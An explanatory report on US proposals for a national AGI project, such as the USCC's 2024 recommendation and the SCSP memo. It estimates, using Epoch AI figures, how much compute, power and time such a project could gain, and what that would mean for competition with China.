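# Could a national AI project bring AGI forward by years, and what would that do to US–China competition?

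## What a national AI project would be, and who has proposed one

A national AI project is a government-led effort that directs a large share of a country's AI money, chips or researchers towards building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The United States had no such project in December 2026. Since 2024, a congressional commission and a think tank have proposed one, and a former OpenAI researcher has predicted one. American AI work is split between companies that compete for the same chips and the same few thousand specialists. Proponents argue that combining these efforts would let the United States reach AGI sooner, perhaps by years, and before China does.

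### The terms

Companies train today's AI models by running a program that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output fits a huge body of text and other data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It depends on how many chips the developer has, how fast they are, how much of that speed the run achieves, and how long the run lasts. For example, an Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts often use as a common unit, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If 100,000 of them run for 100 days at 40 percent of that speed, the total is about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP (own arithmetic, on round numbers). Doubling the number of chips doubles the total, provided that one run can use them all.

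Researchers also make algorithmic progress by finding methods that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, so ten times the compute with methods three times as efficient gives thirty times the effective compute. A government can use contracts or decrees to move existing chips to a national project, but it cannot obtain new methods this way until someone has discovered them.

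The relevant companies are the frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others), which train the most capable models, or ones close to them. Pooling means putting these companies' chips or staff under one project.

### Three forms of project

People use the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" for arrangements that differ greatly in how much they would change. Under coordination, the mildest, the government subsidises private firms, signs long contracts with them and speeds up permits for data centres and power plants, while each firm goes on training its own models. In a consortium, the firms remain separate companies but share facilities that the government helps to pay for, such as one very large data centre on federal land, and agree on who uses them for what. In a single project, which would change the most, the government or a body that answers to it takes over the firms'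 compute and research staff and puts them to work on one training programme.

Coordination through subsidies and permits can increase the total supply of chips and electricity, which benefits every firm, but the largest training run in the country is still limited to what the richest firm can manage alone. A consortium could make a somewhat larger run possible, depending on how its members divide the machines. Only a single project is designed to put most of the country's compute behind one model. Estimates of the time saved that assume full pooling therefore do not apply to a programme of subsidies and permits, even if that programme is also called a national AI project.

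### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, dates that have not yet passed. He thought that the state would not leave so powerful a technology to start-ups, and that private laboratories could not protect their models from Chinese theft. He did not argue that officials do research well. He left the project's legal form open, and suggested a joint venture of cloud companies, AI laboratories and government, perhaps through defence contracts, as one possibility. But he also expected the laboratories to merge their efforts and the few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site, which would in effect make it a single project whatever its legal form.

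The best-known proposal came five months later from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a twelve-member body that Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects US security. The first of the 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. All twelve members voted for the report. They described AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is higher, and a project could meet the first well before the second.

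The recommendation would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. A company with several years of promised federal revenue can borrow and build against it, which is hard to do when funding depends on annual appropriations. The recommendation would also have the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to items that the AI industry needs. DX is the top rating in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government require American suppliers to fill its orders first, so a chip company would have to fill a DX-rated order before its commercial ones.

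Under both clauses, the firms would keep their chips and staff, and the government would become a large customer whose orders are filled first. This is coordination, unlike the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in government-owned laboratories and factories under an Army general. Officials could go further with the same tools and pool compute by purchase, using rated orders to steer most new chips to one chosen builder, but the commissioners did not say they wanted this. One of them, Jacob Helberg, suggested a much more modest step in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. He gave faster permits for data centres as an example of how a public-private partnership might speed up AI. The recommendation contains no funding amount, target date or estimate of how much sooner AGI would come, so it is not evidence that a project would save years. It does show that a bipartisan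 panel found the goal respectable.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded, addressed a memo to the incoming president in January 2025. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* is more concrete about organisation. Its authors wanted:

- a "world-class" computing cluster on a military base near Washington, under a general officer, with the president's AI adviser overseeing it. They chose a base partly because permits and construction go faster there, and took the command structure from Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine programme;
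- a steering committee for six months, on the model of the 1940 committee of scientists that set American work on radar and the bomb in motion;
- a national infrastructure bank that would lend, guarantee loans and take equity stakes, so as to draw in private capital and spare the federal budget.

This proposal falls between coordination and a consortium, with one government-run facility added. It doesn't call for the government to take over the companies, only to clarify who should do what.

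They also wanted several "moonshots" in parallel, which conflicts with the usual argument that a national project should pool resources. They reasoned that AGI "is not a pure hardware game", so the country could support more than one attempt and would raise its chances by trying different routes. If they are right, variety matters more than the size of any one training run, and there is much less reason to pool resources. But if compute is the main constraint, parallel moonshots would divide the compute that a national project was supposed to concentrate. Citing both the Commission and this memo for the claim that "experts want an AI Manhattan Project" therefore combines two plans that rest on different assumptions about what is scarce.

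Both bodies cited Chinese ambition in making their case. The think tank pointed to two Beijing institutes whose stated aim is AGI. However, Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

### What became of the Commission's idea

The Commission kept pressing for the AGI project for a few months, and Axios (2025) interviewed its vice chair, Randall Schriver, and the commissioner Michael Kuiken about it in February 2025. By the end of that year, the Commission had other top priorities. The first item in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is a single federal agency for export controls and sanctions. None of the ten priorities in The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* is an AGI project. The closest is "Quantum First", a national goal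 of leading in quantum computing by 2030. This record is incomplete, because the Commission put its second priority, on advanced technology including AI, into a classified annex.

Schriver and Kuiken, the people most likely to revive the project, had become chair and vice chair of the USCC by the time its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November. *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), from Radio Free Asia's Mandarin service, highlights different AI proposals. For sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, the Commission wants independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It also wants exporters of advanced AI chips to China to certify that their sales do not take manufacturing capacity that American AI needs. The article mentions no AGI programme among the 30 recommendations. This does not prove that the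 Commission dropped the idea, but the Commission plainly no longer leads with it.

The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from March 2026, may explain this. The paper repeats the 2024 definition of AGI, but it warns that China is spreading cheap open models through its factories and collecting industrial data from them, which gives it an advantage that depends less and less on the most advanced chips. A crash programme to train one enormous model would do little to counter that advantage. Attention in Congress has also shifted towards open models. In a joint report from November, the first group of recommendations from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is headed "Build the American Alternative", and the alternative is a competitive American open-weight model.

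### What exists in December 2026

The Trump administration describes AI as a race and declares "We intend to win it" on the White House policy site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. An order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 tells executive agencies to use it, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. Three arrangements behind this language might be mistaken for a national AGI project.

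The largest such effort is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. It joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The White House describes its purpose as solving scientific problems with AI, and in that description gives no budget and claims no authority over private data centres. For scale, the Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* puts all federal spending on AI research and development at about $3.3 billion a year, roughly flat over four years. Genesis pools government laboratories, their scientific data and their supercomputers, but not the frontier developers' training clusters.

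At the end of September 2026, leading AI companies signed a White House accord in which they agreed to internal controls, external audits and regular talks on safety standards. It is voluntary, and the Associated Press report *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026) describes it as the industry policing itself. The accord commits no federal money to building AI and gives the government no say over how the companies use their chips.

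Days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), it will coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on risks, opportunities and the government's role. The report would be due around the start of February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement. Trump's statement mentions no budget and no power to buy or allocate compute. The charter, as described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, has the group consider whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches. In the interview behind MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, talked mostly about audits and how to check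 companies' safety claims. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", which is the argument for a national project, but nothing in the task force's published duties makes it one.

So none of the three efforts pools frontier compute. The country has coordination instead, and some of it matches what Helberg had in mind in 2024. In July 2025, for example, the administration ordered faster federal permits for data centres.

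The US government has shown that it can put heavy pressure on a frontier AI developer. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models, then lifted them at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a private firm sued. Directing a company's chips and researchers for years would be a far larger intervention. It would probably require an act of Congress and would certainly require congressional funding, and Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026) reports that incoming leaders have promised investigations and oversight, with AI companies, chip exports and data centres among the targets.

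### What would have to be true

Suppose that Congress did fund a single project. For it to bring AGI forward by years, all of the following would have to hold.

1. **AGI is still several years off without it.** If the companies would get there in 2029 anyway, a project that starts in 2027 and spends a year organising itself can save about a year at the very most.

2. **The project gathers far more compute than the leading company would have had alone at the same date.** Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, has estimated how large a training run such an effort could reach.

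3. **Compute is what holds AGI back.** If the missing piece is a method, extra chips help only so far as they let researchers run more experiments.

4. **The gain is worth years.** A jump in compute saves only as much time as ordinary growth would have needed to cover the same ground. Either the jump is very large, or AI systems that do AI research turn a modest head start into a long one.

5. **The merger costs less time than it saves.** Competing teams try different ideas, and some researchers would leave sooner than work for the government behind a security clearance.

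A national project would put the US years ahead of China only if a sixth claim is also true, that China cannot close the gap by stealing the models, copying the methods or starting its own project.

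## How much computing power a project could gather

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that a US national project could complete a training run as large as 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years earlier than the ordinary growth of training compute would allow. That is about 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3, the largest model at the time, and nearly 10,000 times that used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

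Berg and Ho asked what the physical limits would allow if Washington started a national AI project, consolidated private firms' computing resources, and spent as large a share of national income as it once spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. They were not recommending or predicting such a project.

### Two routes to the estimate

Their first route starts from money. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, equal to about $122 billion a year today. NASA took about 0.8 percent at the height of the Apollo programme, or $244 billion a year. (That is the whole agency's budget, not Apollo's alone.) Berg and Ho assume $244 billion in each of three years, so Apollo's peak becomes the project's average. The rest of the sum goes like this:

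1. Hardware takes 80 percent of the money, or $195 billion a year.
2. In the first year a dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second. Chips give 30 percent more for the money each year, so the three years' purchases add up to about 1.7 × 10^22 operations a second, or roughly 17 million H100 equivalents.
3. The chips run for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent of their top speed. That gives 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP.
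4. The developers train with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers in step 2. Doubling gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

Using the Manhattan Project's share of GDP instead would halve the result. Steps 3 and 4 are also somewhat generous. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, puts typical utilization at 30 to 40 percent and warns that 8-bit training may not deliver the full doubling, because it can produce worse models or lower utilization. At 30 percent utilization and with no gain from 8-bit training, the same money buys 4.4 × 10^28 FLOP, a little over a third of the stated figure (own arithmetic). The timing is also tight. A 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to begin in September, and chips bought with the last few months' money would arrive too late for it.

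The second route starts from Nvidia's revenue instead of a budget. Berg and Ho extrapolated that revenue, multiplied it by the US share of the world's AI compute, and allowed for depreciation. They put existing American hardware at about $99 billion and future US spending on hardware at about $230 billion a year, which comes to 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. They say these would yield about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, but the first route's settings give 1.9 × 10^29 (own arithmetic). The difference hardly matters, since the lower number is very close to their headline estimate.

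The second route includes no government money. It counts the chips that American companies were going to buy anyway, and Berg and Ho note that Apollo-scale spending is in line with the trend in those purchases. So the two years they find must come from something other than government spending.

Grok 3 used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP and finished its main training in early January 2025. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, it will reach 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP by January 2028. The project's run is about eight times that, equal to a year and a half of growth, or closer to two years if the trend is drawn from GPT-4 instead (these comparisons are our own rough arithmetic). Berg and Ho attribute a factor of 4 to 5 to pooling alone. The remaining factor of just under two most likely comes from their assumption that every chip in the country goes to one run, which no company does with its own chips.

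Berg and Ho also mention that the arithmetic leaves out the time needed for test runs. Developers normally work up to a very large training run through a series of smaller ones, which take time however many chips are available. Berg and Ho suspect that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected.

### What public money would still add

Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that private spending on AI-related data centres, computers and networking equipment was about 0.8 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, the same share that NASA had at its peak during Apollo. Epoch AI reached this figure by adding up data-centre construction, networking equipment, and US investment in computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend.

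The companies' own budgets are larger still, partly because they include facilities abroad and things other than AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count made after their first-quarter results. That is roughly three times a year of Apollo-scale spending, and about as much as Berg and Ho's project would spend over all three years (own arithmetic). With Oracle included, the total was $155 billion in 2022 and $226 billion in 2024, and the forecast for 2026 is $755 billion.

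A government that wants to help might therefore look for the point at which private money runs out, which doesn't seem to have come yet. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists an August case study of Anthropic, which concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute. But it also lists a June finding that the capital spending of the five big builders was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow or draw down savings. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, they could keep increasing their compute fourfold a year only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic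 growth.

The Treasury could keep paying for longer than shareholders would, but the gain in compute would be small. If the industry is already spending $1 trillion a year, another $244 billion would buy at most about a quarter more compute, equal to about two months of growth at the fourfold annual rate (own arithmetic).

Even those two months assume that suppliers can make a quarter more chips. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, examined each step of the supply chain and found two bottlenecks. One is advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory on a shared base. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does most of this work. The other is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips fast enough to keep an AI processor supplied with data. Silicon wafers were not scarce. AI chips used at most 3 percent of TSMC's two most advanced lines in 2023, and Dean thought they would need no more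 than about 40 percent by 2027. He expected packaging and memory to limit the growth of chip production to about 1.65 times a year. Better chip designs would multiply that by another 1.35, for total growth of about 2.25 times a year in H100 equivalents.

Supply has done somewhat better than that. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100 equivalents sold and perhaps 16 million in operation. But memory has become a worry in the way Dean described. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) said high-bandwidth memory was starting to become a binding constraint as models grow. It noted that the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70 percent of the world's computer memory and most of its high-bandwidth memory.

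When factories can't produce more in the short run, a new buyer with a large budget mainly drives up the price. Private demand has already done this. Epoch reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and considers demand from Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause.

Suppose that buyers worldwide spend $1 trillion on a year's fixed output of chips, and that Washington adds $244 billion while nobody else cuts a budget. Prices rise by 24 percent, and the project gets about a fifth of the new chips. If the world's stock triples during that year, two thirds of all chips are new, so the project holds about 13 percent of the total. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025. Under these assumptions, a year of Apollo-scale spending without any pooling gives the project roughly OpenAI's share of the world's compute, but the world has no more compute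 than it would have had without the project (own arithmetic). OpenAI's bill for 2026 is far smaller, at about $50 billion, but OpenAI rents most of its machines, which spreads their price over several years.

Most of the chips that the project bought in this way would otherwise have gone to other American companies, because those companies are the main buyers. The government would in effect be pooling the companies' computing power, but it would pay more and get less than if it had persuaded them to share.

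Public money could also increase the supply of chips, but more slowly. Suppliers limit their expansion to the demand they trust will last. When Dean wrote, TSMC had announced plans to expand its packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year, and SK Hynix was projecting similar growth in demand for its memory. A government could persuade them to build more by signing firm orders for five years ahead. The extra chips would arrive only after the new production lines were running, which would be too late for a training run in 2027.

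### What pooling would add

Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much compute, and that this would move scaling forward by about a year. They had little data on who used which chips. There is more now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents:

- OpenAI: 1,743,000
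- Google DeepMind: 1,583,000
- Anthropic: 1,190,000
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 996,000
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI: 615,000

The sum is 6.1 million, or 3.5 times what OpenAI had (own arithmetic). This estimate is quite uncertain, partly because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between research, cloud customers and its other services. DeepMind's compute might have been anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Changing any one company's figure to either end of its range gives a multiple over the largest company of between 2.8 and 3.9, somewhat below Berg and Ho's 4 to 5.

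But these five developers used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest was rented to other customers, used to choose the posts and advertisements in people's feeds, or used to run smaller models. A government could in principle take that compute too. Epoch AI calculates that at the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the AI compute it tracks. The table compares three levels of ambition, with OpenAI's compute as the baseline.

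| What the project takes over | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Equivalent growth at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the five frontier developers | 6.1 million | 3.5 | 11 months |
| All AI chips of the five largest owners | about 11 million | 6.5 | 16 months |
| Every AI chip operating in the world | about 16 million | 9 | 19 months |

The multiples and months are this report's own calculations, and the last two rows assume 16 million chips in operation. The third row is included only as an upper limit. Even if one government commandeered all of the world's AI chips, the largest project would be only a little more than a year and a half ahead of where growth would have taken it. The second row would require shutting down much of the cloud business and the systems that earn Google and Meta their advertising revenue. It also includes some data centres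 in other countries.

Not all of the pooled compute is free for training either. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve its products to around a billion people. If the other companies divide their chips the same way, a project that leaves every company's services running gets half of the 6.1 million chips. That is still 3.5 times what OpenAI would have for research alone, because OpenAI also uses half of its own chips for services. If the project switches the services off, it has about seven times OpenAI's research compute, which is worth about 17 months of growth (own arithmetic), but it loses the revenue that pays for the chips.

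Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research compute at the three developers Epoch has examined, including OpenAI. The rest went to experiments and unreleased models. A project could put all its compute into one giant run, as Berg and Ho assume in their estimate, but its researchers would then have none for experiments during the run's 100 days.

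Another reason to expect less from pooling in future is that the market is already concentrating compute in fewer companies. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch gives an illustration in which two companies together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. They hold two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths within five. Once a single company has 40 percent, a project that took every other chip on Earth would multiply that company's compute by only 2.5, which is about eight months of growth at a fourfold annual rate (own arithmetic).

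But the total has grown faster than Berg and Ho expected. The five largest owners had about 14 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, counting chips delivered but not yet switched on. Epoch thinks the world's compute will roughly triple again in 2026, or at least double. If these five keep pace, they will have 28 to 43 million by the end of the year (own arithmetic). The 27 million chips that Berg and Ho predicted for the end of 2027 therefore probably exist already, about a year early and without a national project. This makes a larger training run possible, but pooling wouldn't save more time, because the leading companies' own compute has grown at least as fast.

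### How much electricity the run would need

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100 equivalents would draw 7.4 gigawatts (GW). That is more than New York City's average of 5.7 GW and a huge load for one place, but they judged that it could be supplied. The 7.4 GW estimate looks far too low, and we can trace the reason in their notes. The check below is this report's own.

Berg and Ho start from a server with eight H100s that draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. At that rate, 27 million chips would draw 34 GW, or 38 GW with 10 percent added for cooling and other overhead. They also assume that energy efficiency improves by 40 percent a year as newer chips arrive, which over two years lowers the total to about 19 GW. Getting from there to 7.4 GW takes another factor of about 0.4, which matches the utilization they list among their assumptions.

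Utilization is the share of a chip's top arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. A chip at 40 percent spends the rest of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Its memory and network links stay active while it waits, so it draws only a little less than its maximum power. According to EPRI, low utilization means that a developer needs more chips, and therefore more power, for the same run. Berg and Ho had already applied the 0.4 to the computing their chips deliver. By applying it to the electricity as well, they assume that a chip doing 40 percent of the work uses 40 percent of the power. Epoch AI has since estimated the power draw of the world's AI chips by counting each one at its full rated power.

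Several independent figures can serve as a test. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of capacity for the end of 2025, or nearly 1,100 watts for each of its 1.74 million H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives Epoch's estimate that those 15 million needed over 10 GW. That figure may well cover only the chips, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only their rated power and puts a data centre's total draw at about twice that. Dean expected 550 watts per H100 equivalent by the end of 2027. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is due to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents running on about 1.6 GW in early 2028, or 440 watts each before cooling.

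| Basis | Watts per H100 equivalent | Power for 27 million |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, as published | 274 | 7.4 GW |
| Meta's Hyperion, planned for 2028, without cooling | 440 | 12 GW |
| Dean's forecast for 2027 | 550 | 15 GW |
| World stock in early 2026, per The Decoder | over 670 | over 18 GW |
| Berg and Ho's inputs without the factor of 0.4 | about 710 | 19 GW |
| OpenAI's capacity, end of 2025 | 1,090 | 29 GW |

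The last row is too high for 2027 because it reflects older chips, and the Hyperion row is too low because most of the 27 million would be older than Hyperion's chips. A figure between 15 and 20 GW seems right. The published 274 watts is less than the 440 watts that Nvidia's B200, which first shipped in late 2024, needs for the same amount of computing, according to the specifications EPRI quotes. The 440 watts doesn't include the chip's server or any cooling.

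This makes a single giant site less plausible. Berg and Ho pointed out that the country already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027, which is more than the 7.4 GW their run would need but only about half of 19 GW. They also considered enlarging one of two sites already under way, in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, with power taken from nearby plants. Bringing either site up to 7.4 GW would take about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. Reaching 19 GW would take about 10 percent of Texas's or 30 percent of Pennsylvania's (own arithmetic).

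The easiest way to reduce the chips and power needed is to train for longer. For the same total computing power, a 200-day run needs half as many chips and half as much power as a 100-day run, and a 300-day run needs a third, or 9 million chips and about 6 GW. Most recent frontier runs have lasted around 100 days, partly because companies are afraid of falling behind one another. EPRI cites research that puts the useful limit at 14 to 15 months, beyond which a developer does better to wait for improved chips and methods. A project with no domestic rival could accept a longer run, but a 300-day run would have to start around the beginning of March 2027 to finish by the end of that year.

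### Where the run could take place

No single site, built or planned, has close to enough power for the run. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts for its computers. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 followed with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene with 824. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Together, the five largest planned sites come to about 9,000 megawatts, roughly half of what the run needs, and four of them will not be complete until 2028.

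The gap is similar when measured in computing power. Epoch AI expected the largest single site to hold about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in mid-2026, and 3.7 million when Hyperion opens. The largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a single site will hold 27 million in early 2029 (this report's calculation), more than a year after the date Berg and Ho had in mind.

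A run of this size in 2027 would therefore have to use many data centres at once. Berg and Ho knew this was an option, and analysed the single site only because it was the hardest case for power. Spreading the run out greatly eases the electricity problem because most of the chips are already in buildings with power, so a project that left them there would need contracts and optical fibre rather than new power stations. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* puts total US AI capacity at about 5 GW in 2025, and by mid-2026 AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, much of it in the United States.

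Splitting the training across sites would make the engineering harder. While a model trains, all the machines keep changing the same set of numbers and must constantly exchange those changes. Google has trained its Gemini models across data centres in several metropolitan areas, so the method works at some scale. EPRI says that signals travel fast enough, in principle, to link sites thousands of miles apart, but that the delays make training less efficient and that the fibre links would have to be very large. It expected the largest run to draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028, and wasn't sure that even a 10 GW run spread over several sites would be feasible by 2030. A run of 15 to 20 GW in 2027 would be far larger than any that anyone has tried.

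If the project wanted new sites, it would face the same queues as companies do. Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale data centres can go up in two years or less, and xAI once brought a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days. Getting electricity takes longer than constructing the buildings. Ostrovsky describes grid connections as the bottleneck for AI companies, which is why many now generate power on site, usually with gas turbines. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that developers of the largest proposed campuses, of several gigawatts each, intend to build and run their own off-grid supply. So many buyers want new turbines that there is a backlog of orders, as Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially* mentions. Earlier work at Epoch found that power plants above 3 GW normally take about five years to build. Berg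 and Ho think that a determined government could go much faster, and cite Egypt's programme of very large gas plants as a precedent.

Power plants cost much less than chips. Berg and Ho estimate that the generating capacity for their 7.4 GW would cost about $8 billion. At the same rate, 19 GW would cost about $20 billion (own arithmetic), less than a tenth of one year's Apollo-scale budget.

The existing grid also has spare capacity, because utilities size it for the few hours of highest demand. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that data centres could make 76 GW of it available by partly shutting down during those hours, which would cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent. Companies have been slow to do this because training needs a steady power supply and idle chips are expensive. A government that controlled both the training schedule and the terms of the grid connection might find it easier.

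### What the Defense Production Act could speed up

Berg and Ho rely on the legal authority of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that federal officials used more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. The act is the basis for the DX rating, which the USCC wanted to use to put the AI industry's needs first. The Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating, called AAA.

A rated order could help a lot if the project is waiting for turbines, transformers or switchgear from American factories, because it would move the project from the back of a long queue to the front. But the factory would make no more turbines than before, so each one that goes to the project would reach someone else late, often another data centre or a utility that needs to supply one. Rated orders for Nvidia's chips would again amount to pooling, though they would work faster than buying on the open market, and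 the Treasury would not have to outbid other buyers.

The act can't do much about the tightest bottlenecks in chip supply, because they are abroad. The US government cannot order TSMC in Taiwan to package more chips or SK Hynix in South Korea to produce more stacked memory. Importing servers from Mexico doesn't avoid the problem, because most of them contain Taiwanese chips, according to the economics newsletter Apricitas.

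Berg and Ho go further and say that the act lets the government requisition power plants. This is doubtful, because Congress let the original law's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. Priority over new orders is a much weaker power than taking a working plant from its customers. If the project needed a tenth of Texas's electricity, it would probably have to ask Congress for a new law, over objections from Texas.

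Such a law is most likely in a war or something close to it, and Berg and Ho name a conflict over Taiwan as one setting in which a national project might begin. They add that Nvidia would be less likely to deliver the chips during such a conflict. If the chips didn't arrive, the project would have to make do with the machines already in the country, and pooling them would be the only method still available to it.

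## From more computing power to earlier AGI

A year's growth in computing power alone produces less than a year of AI progress, because models also improve through better methods, and pooling chips doesn't directly speed those up. For example, a project that reached 2029's level of compute in 2028 would still train with 2028's methods.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that the largest training run grows by a factor g every year, and that a project multiplies it once by M. Ordinary growth would have needed t years to cover the same ground, where g^t = M. Solving for t gives:

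time gained = ln(M) / ln(g)

Berg and Ho estimate the gain from pooling at 4 to 5 times, so this calculation uses M = 4.5. With compute growing fourfold a year, dividing the natural logarithm of 4.5 (1.50) by that of 4 (1.39) shows that pooling would bring a given level of compute forward by about 1.1 years.

To calculate how much earlier a capability arrives, g has to be the yearly growth in effective compute. If compute grows 4-fold a year and better methods triple what each unit of it can do, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year. The same multiple of 4.5 then brings capability forward by ln 4.5 / ln 12 = 1.50 / 2.48 = 0.6 years, or about 7 months. Pulling compute forward by two years (M = 4 × 4 = 16) brings capability forward by about 13 months.

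The answer depends heavily on how fast methods improve. The table keeps compute growth at fourfold a year throughout (own arithmetic).

| Yearly gain from better methods | Time gained by pooling (M = 4.5) | Time gained by a two-year compute jump (M = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 24 months |
| 2× | 9 months | 16 months |
| 3× | 7 months | 13 months |
| 6× | 6 months | 10 months |
| 10× | 5 months | 9 months |
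| 50× | 3 months | 6 months |

So anyone who expects AGI soon because methods are improving quickly should expect a compute project to save little time. The newer chip data suggest a multiple of 3.5 for the five frontier developers, which would save 6 months in the 3× row.

A jump in compute would bring AGI forward by more if ordinary growth slowed. If the companies could only double their compute each year while methods still improved threefold, pooling their compute would gain 10 months and the 16-fold jump about 19 (own arithmetic). The case for a national project is therefore strongest if private money is running out.

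### How fast methods improve

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate it as the improvement in performance that growth in compute doesn't explain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated about 3× a year from hundreds of older models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. Its main estimate from that scale was 6× a year, and a simpler regression gave 20×.

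Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects these and other estimates and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3× to 60×. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× in 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes him but warns that similar published rates can measure different things.

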